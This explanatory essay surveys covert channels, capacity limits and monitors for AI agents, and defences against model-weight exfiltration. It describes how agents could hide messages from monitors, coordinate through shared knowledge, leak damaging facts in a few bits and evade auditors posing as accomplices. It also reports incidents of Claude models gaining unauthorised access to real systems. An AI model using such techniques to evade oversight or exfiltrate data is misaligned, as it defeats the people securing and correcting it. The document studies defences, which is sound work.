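Schroeder de Witt thinks AI agents fit this description much better than ordinary programs. A learned agent has no complete specification to check its behaviour against. Training can settle on any of many equally good conventions, so an outsider who can't repeat the training can't predict what a signal will mean. Capable agents may also be able to hide messages from any monitor with realistic computing power. The known methods for this all have preconditions, such as a shared secret key or enough randomness in the visible messages, and none guarantees that a hidden message will survive if the monitor alters what it passes on.

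### Three conditions

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary limits often meet the condition on capacity when a thief needs a lot of data to do harm, but rarely when the harm depends on one fact, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. If only one person in a hundred has the diagnosis, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the limit has to be lower still.

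Even that may not be low enough. A yes-or-no signal that arrives wrong 40 per cent of the time has a capacity of 0.03 bits per use, yet if a secret has two equally likely values, the signal raises a spy's chance of guessing it from 50 to 60 per cent. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. He says that meeting it against a strategic sender requires removing the channel, not just reducing it. To prevent the harm, a designer would need to apply this stricter standard to the channel's total use over the life of the secret.

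### Objections and replies

The argument is conceptual and includes no new experiments. An appendix collects other researchers' findings that bear on its assumptions. For instance, language models often converge on the same convention in games that reward coordination, and some early evidence suggests they can hide simple messages. But none of the work it describes tests the whole sequence, in which one agent picks the most damaging fact and sends it through a limited-capacity channel, and a second agent understands it and acts on it. Preliminary results suggest that agents coordinate more reliably when they interact repeatedly or share reference material, so agents that have never interacted may do so less reliably.

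Schroeder de Witt draws too sharp a contrast between AI and ordinary programs in writing that a specified program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record. The person who wrote the program may well have a reason. A Trojan horse could always look for one particular field, just as one in the satellite system could report only whether a harvest had failed. With an AI, nobody has to choose the field or agree on a code beforehand. It can read a kind of record that its owner never anticipated and still find the damaging line. Capacity limits were therefore already weak against a well-informed spy, and strategic AI would make that kind of attack available to many more people.

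Another objection is that this is only compression. Shared knowledge acts as a codebook, and Lampson's problem always allowed the sender to use any code. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description but says he is concerned with what the code preserves, since a strategic sender keeps whatever will do the most harm.

He also acknowledges that information-flow theory had already used gain functions to weigh leaks by their consequences. He replies that an analyst has to specify the gain function in advance, whereas strategic agents choose the target themselves. This reply is only partly convincing, because the factor-of-*k* bound holds for every gain function without losses, including whichever one the agents choose.

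A defender can also use capable AI to interpret messages and look for hidden channels. Schroeder de Witt expects the agents to benefit more, because AI would mostly help the defender with monitoring and reducing capacity, and he doubts that these limit harm. His note does not consider that a defender could also use a capable model to find the fact in a record that would be most damaging if leaked, and remove it before the service sees the record. This would fail only where the service needs that fact to do its job, as a lender's software needs the credit score.

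This argument differs most from the proposals for oracle AI in who receives the output, since an oracle's only reader may be an honest customer. The note does not discuss that case directly, but its condition about shared knowledge seems to cover it, because the AI would have nobody to conspire with.

The danger then comes from a misleading answer, which the AI can give without an accomplice. The customer has already told it what every permitted answer means, so it can pick the one that would do the most damage. The worst answer on the list therefore sets the limit on harm. If copies of the same model can also read the answers, they could act as accomplices, and they would share far more background than Lampson's service and its owner.

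### Why rate limits suit model weights

A limit on outbound data works much better for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights of a large model take up an enormous amount of space, and part of them is worth far less than the whole, so even a thief who chooses carefully what to leak can't replace them with a short message. The table compares how long the weights and some smaller secrets would take to send over a connection running continuously at full speed.

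| Secret | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | over 250,000 years |
| Description of a training method | 10 kilobytes | less than a millisecond | 22 hours |
| Exact credit score | 10 bits | less than a millisecond | 10 seconds |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | less than a millisecond | 1 second |

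At 1 bit per second, stealing the weights is impractical. But a thief could get the training method within a day, and it might be worth almost as much to a rival laboratory.

AI companies have started to use such limits. Anthropic reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. The controls were among more than 100 new security measures that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic considered them more experimental than the others.

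Anthropic did not publish a rate, and it did not yet rely on the limit alone. Its security systems could also block transfers that used an unusual amount of bandwidth. Over time, the company expected to lower the rate until a thief would have great difficulty finishing before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. Defenders would still need to detect the theft. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, and it saw them as a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case these became necessary. It designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and they did not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that targeted the company specifically.

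*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, is also meant to withstand those governments. It would keep the weights of the most sensitive models in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit would hold even if nobody noticed an attempted theft. The draft gives no figure for this limit, and each organisation would set its own based on the size of the model and how long it wanted a theft to take.

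The draft explicitly assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and calls for other controls where they aren't. It also accepts heavy restrictions on moving data. Enclaves may not connect to each other over a network, and any transfer too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, a problem the draft leaves open.

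To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or sending only high-level plans for experiments that less capable models would then carry out. Such a plan is short but can have large consequences, so a limit chosen to protect the weights would let harmful plans through as easily as useful ones. They recognise that a misaligned model might try to steal its own weights or sabotage research. Some of their defences against spies would help here, but they left measures designed specifically for misaligned models to later versions of the draft.

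### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company that sells access to its model can't restrict outbound data to 1 bit per second. Its servers may send customers hundreds of gigabytes a day, and an intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a language model's answers for hidden data by generating them a second time. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. If the random numbers come from a known starting value, a separate trusted server can repeat the process and check whether it gets the same tokens. Small differences in arithmetic between machines cause some mismatches even when no data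 is hidden, so the server estimates how likely each mismatch is and flags those that are too improbable. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the kinds of mismatch that also occur by accident.

In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left an intruder with less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity. For a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte of data each day, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

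Rinberg and colleagues explain why the delay matters. If 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be over before anyone can respond. Security staff have a chance to stop a theft that takes days or weeks, and if it takes many months, the model may no longer be worth having.

This check shows that the server ran the right model and picked tokens properly, but it doesn't show why the model preferred those tokens. It could therefore catch an intruder who tampers with the answers, but it does not protect against an AI that chooses to leak something in them, such as a model that gives away its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

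A limit sized for the original weights may also be too loose. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compressing the weights first could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days.

### What ten bits can convey

Defenders can compress data too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested a system in which a strong model answers yes-or-no questions instead of sending text. A weaker model attempts a problem, asks the strong model ten questions about its attempt, and revises its solution using the answers. Only the answers, one bit each, have to leave the secure environment. The questions don't have to enter it, because the strong model can run a copy of the weaker one to reproduce them.

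The weaker model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger one Claude Opus 4.5. On problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not, Haiku reached the right answer after the ten bits in 23 to 72 per cent of cases on easier tests, and in 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 12 problems.

Haiku often did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so most of this improvement did not come from the ten bits. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 19 per cent of its failures on its own and 23 per cent with help from Opus. Across all eight tests, using Opus's answers instead of its own changed Haiku's success rate by between −4 and +9 percentage points. Opus could also see the correct solution, which it would not be able to do in real use.

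Sometimes, though, a single bit was enough to fix an error. In one problem, Haiku misread the phrase "10 times more", asked whether its reading was right, and could correct the mistake once Opus answered "no". Two models that share so much knowledge need very little communication to fix an error, and strategic agents could also benefit from this. Here, however, Haiku chose the questions, so an honest Opus could not choose what each bit was about. A dishonest Opus could answer falsely, or use the ten bits to send a message to somebody else.

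Rinberg and colleagues suggest a layered system in which the more capable a model is, the fewer bits it may send. They point out that this assumes risk rises with capability, and that a thief with access to the strong model could use the same method to get more out of every bit.

### Budgets for an agent's messages

AI agents that send emails or use other software can't do their work in ten bits. Designers have instead tried to let the useful message through and limit what an agent can hide in and around it. *AgenticOS* proposes fixed formats, time windows and padding, but the design is conceptual, with no measurements and no figure for the capacity that would remain. The paper concedes that waiting for the next time window may make an agent slower.

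*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a working system from a company called Enclawed and reports measurements. The system gives each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a steady rate. It estimates the most bits a message could be hiding and subtracts that number from the budget. Once the budget runs out, the system delays or blocks further suspicious messages. It also rewrites messages in a standard form to remove variations that mean nothing to a human reader, and can release them at fixed intervals.

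Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in text, images, sound and the timing of messages, and measured how much a matching receiver could recover. With every protection switched on, the receivers recovered nothing from the text or its timing. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, but sending messages at fixed intervals closed it. The protections could only limit one image channel to 3 bits per image, because removing it would have ruined the pictures.

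The default settings were much weaker. They avoided any change that might damage a legitimate message, and reduced the capacity of the text channels by only 60 per cent on average. Several channels stayed fully open, although the system logged their use. Fixed intervals delay messages, so Metere left them off by default. Developers of multilevel systems had faced the same choice between speed and security.

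A result of zero applies only to the fifteen hiding methods that Metere tried, and a more inventive sender might find another that works. The evidence for fuzzy time in the VAX kernel had the same weakness, because its designers measured only the attacks they built themselves.

Rewriting a message also can't remove a secret the agent has put into its meaning. If an agent's job is to report whether a bank has approved a loan, the answer itself may be the harmful fact, and any faithful rewording will preserve it. Metere also accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. An oracle that must answer at a fixed time avoids this, but most agents send messages only when they have something to report.

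### Other exits and the difficulty of audit

Limiting one channel helps only if the others are closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a model also took unauthorised actions on the internet, but the testers had deliberately given it access, so this was misuse of an open channel rather than an escape.

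Auditing may also become harder. Schroeder de Witt expects a problem with tests in which an auditor poses as an accomplice to see whether an agent will leak secrets. Agents that can verify each other's identity would recognise the impostor and send nothing, so the auditor would find no leak even if agents regularly used the channel.
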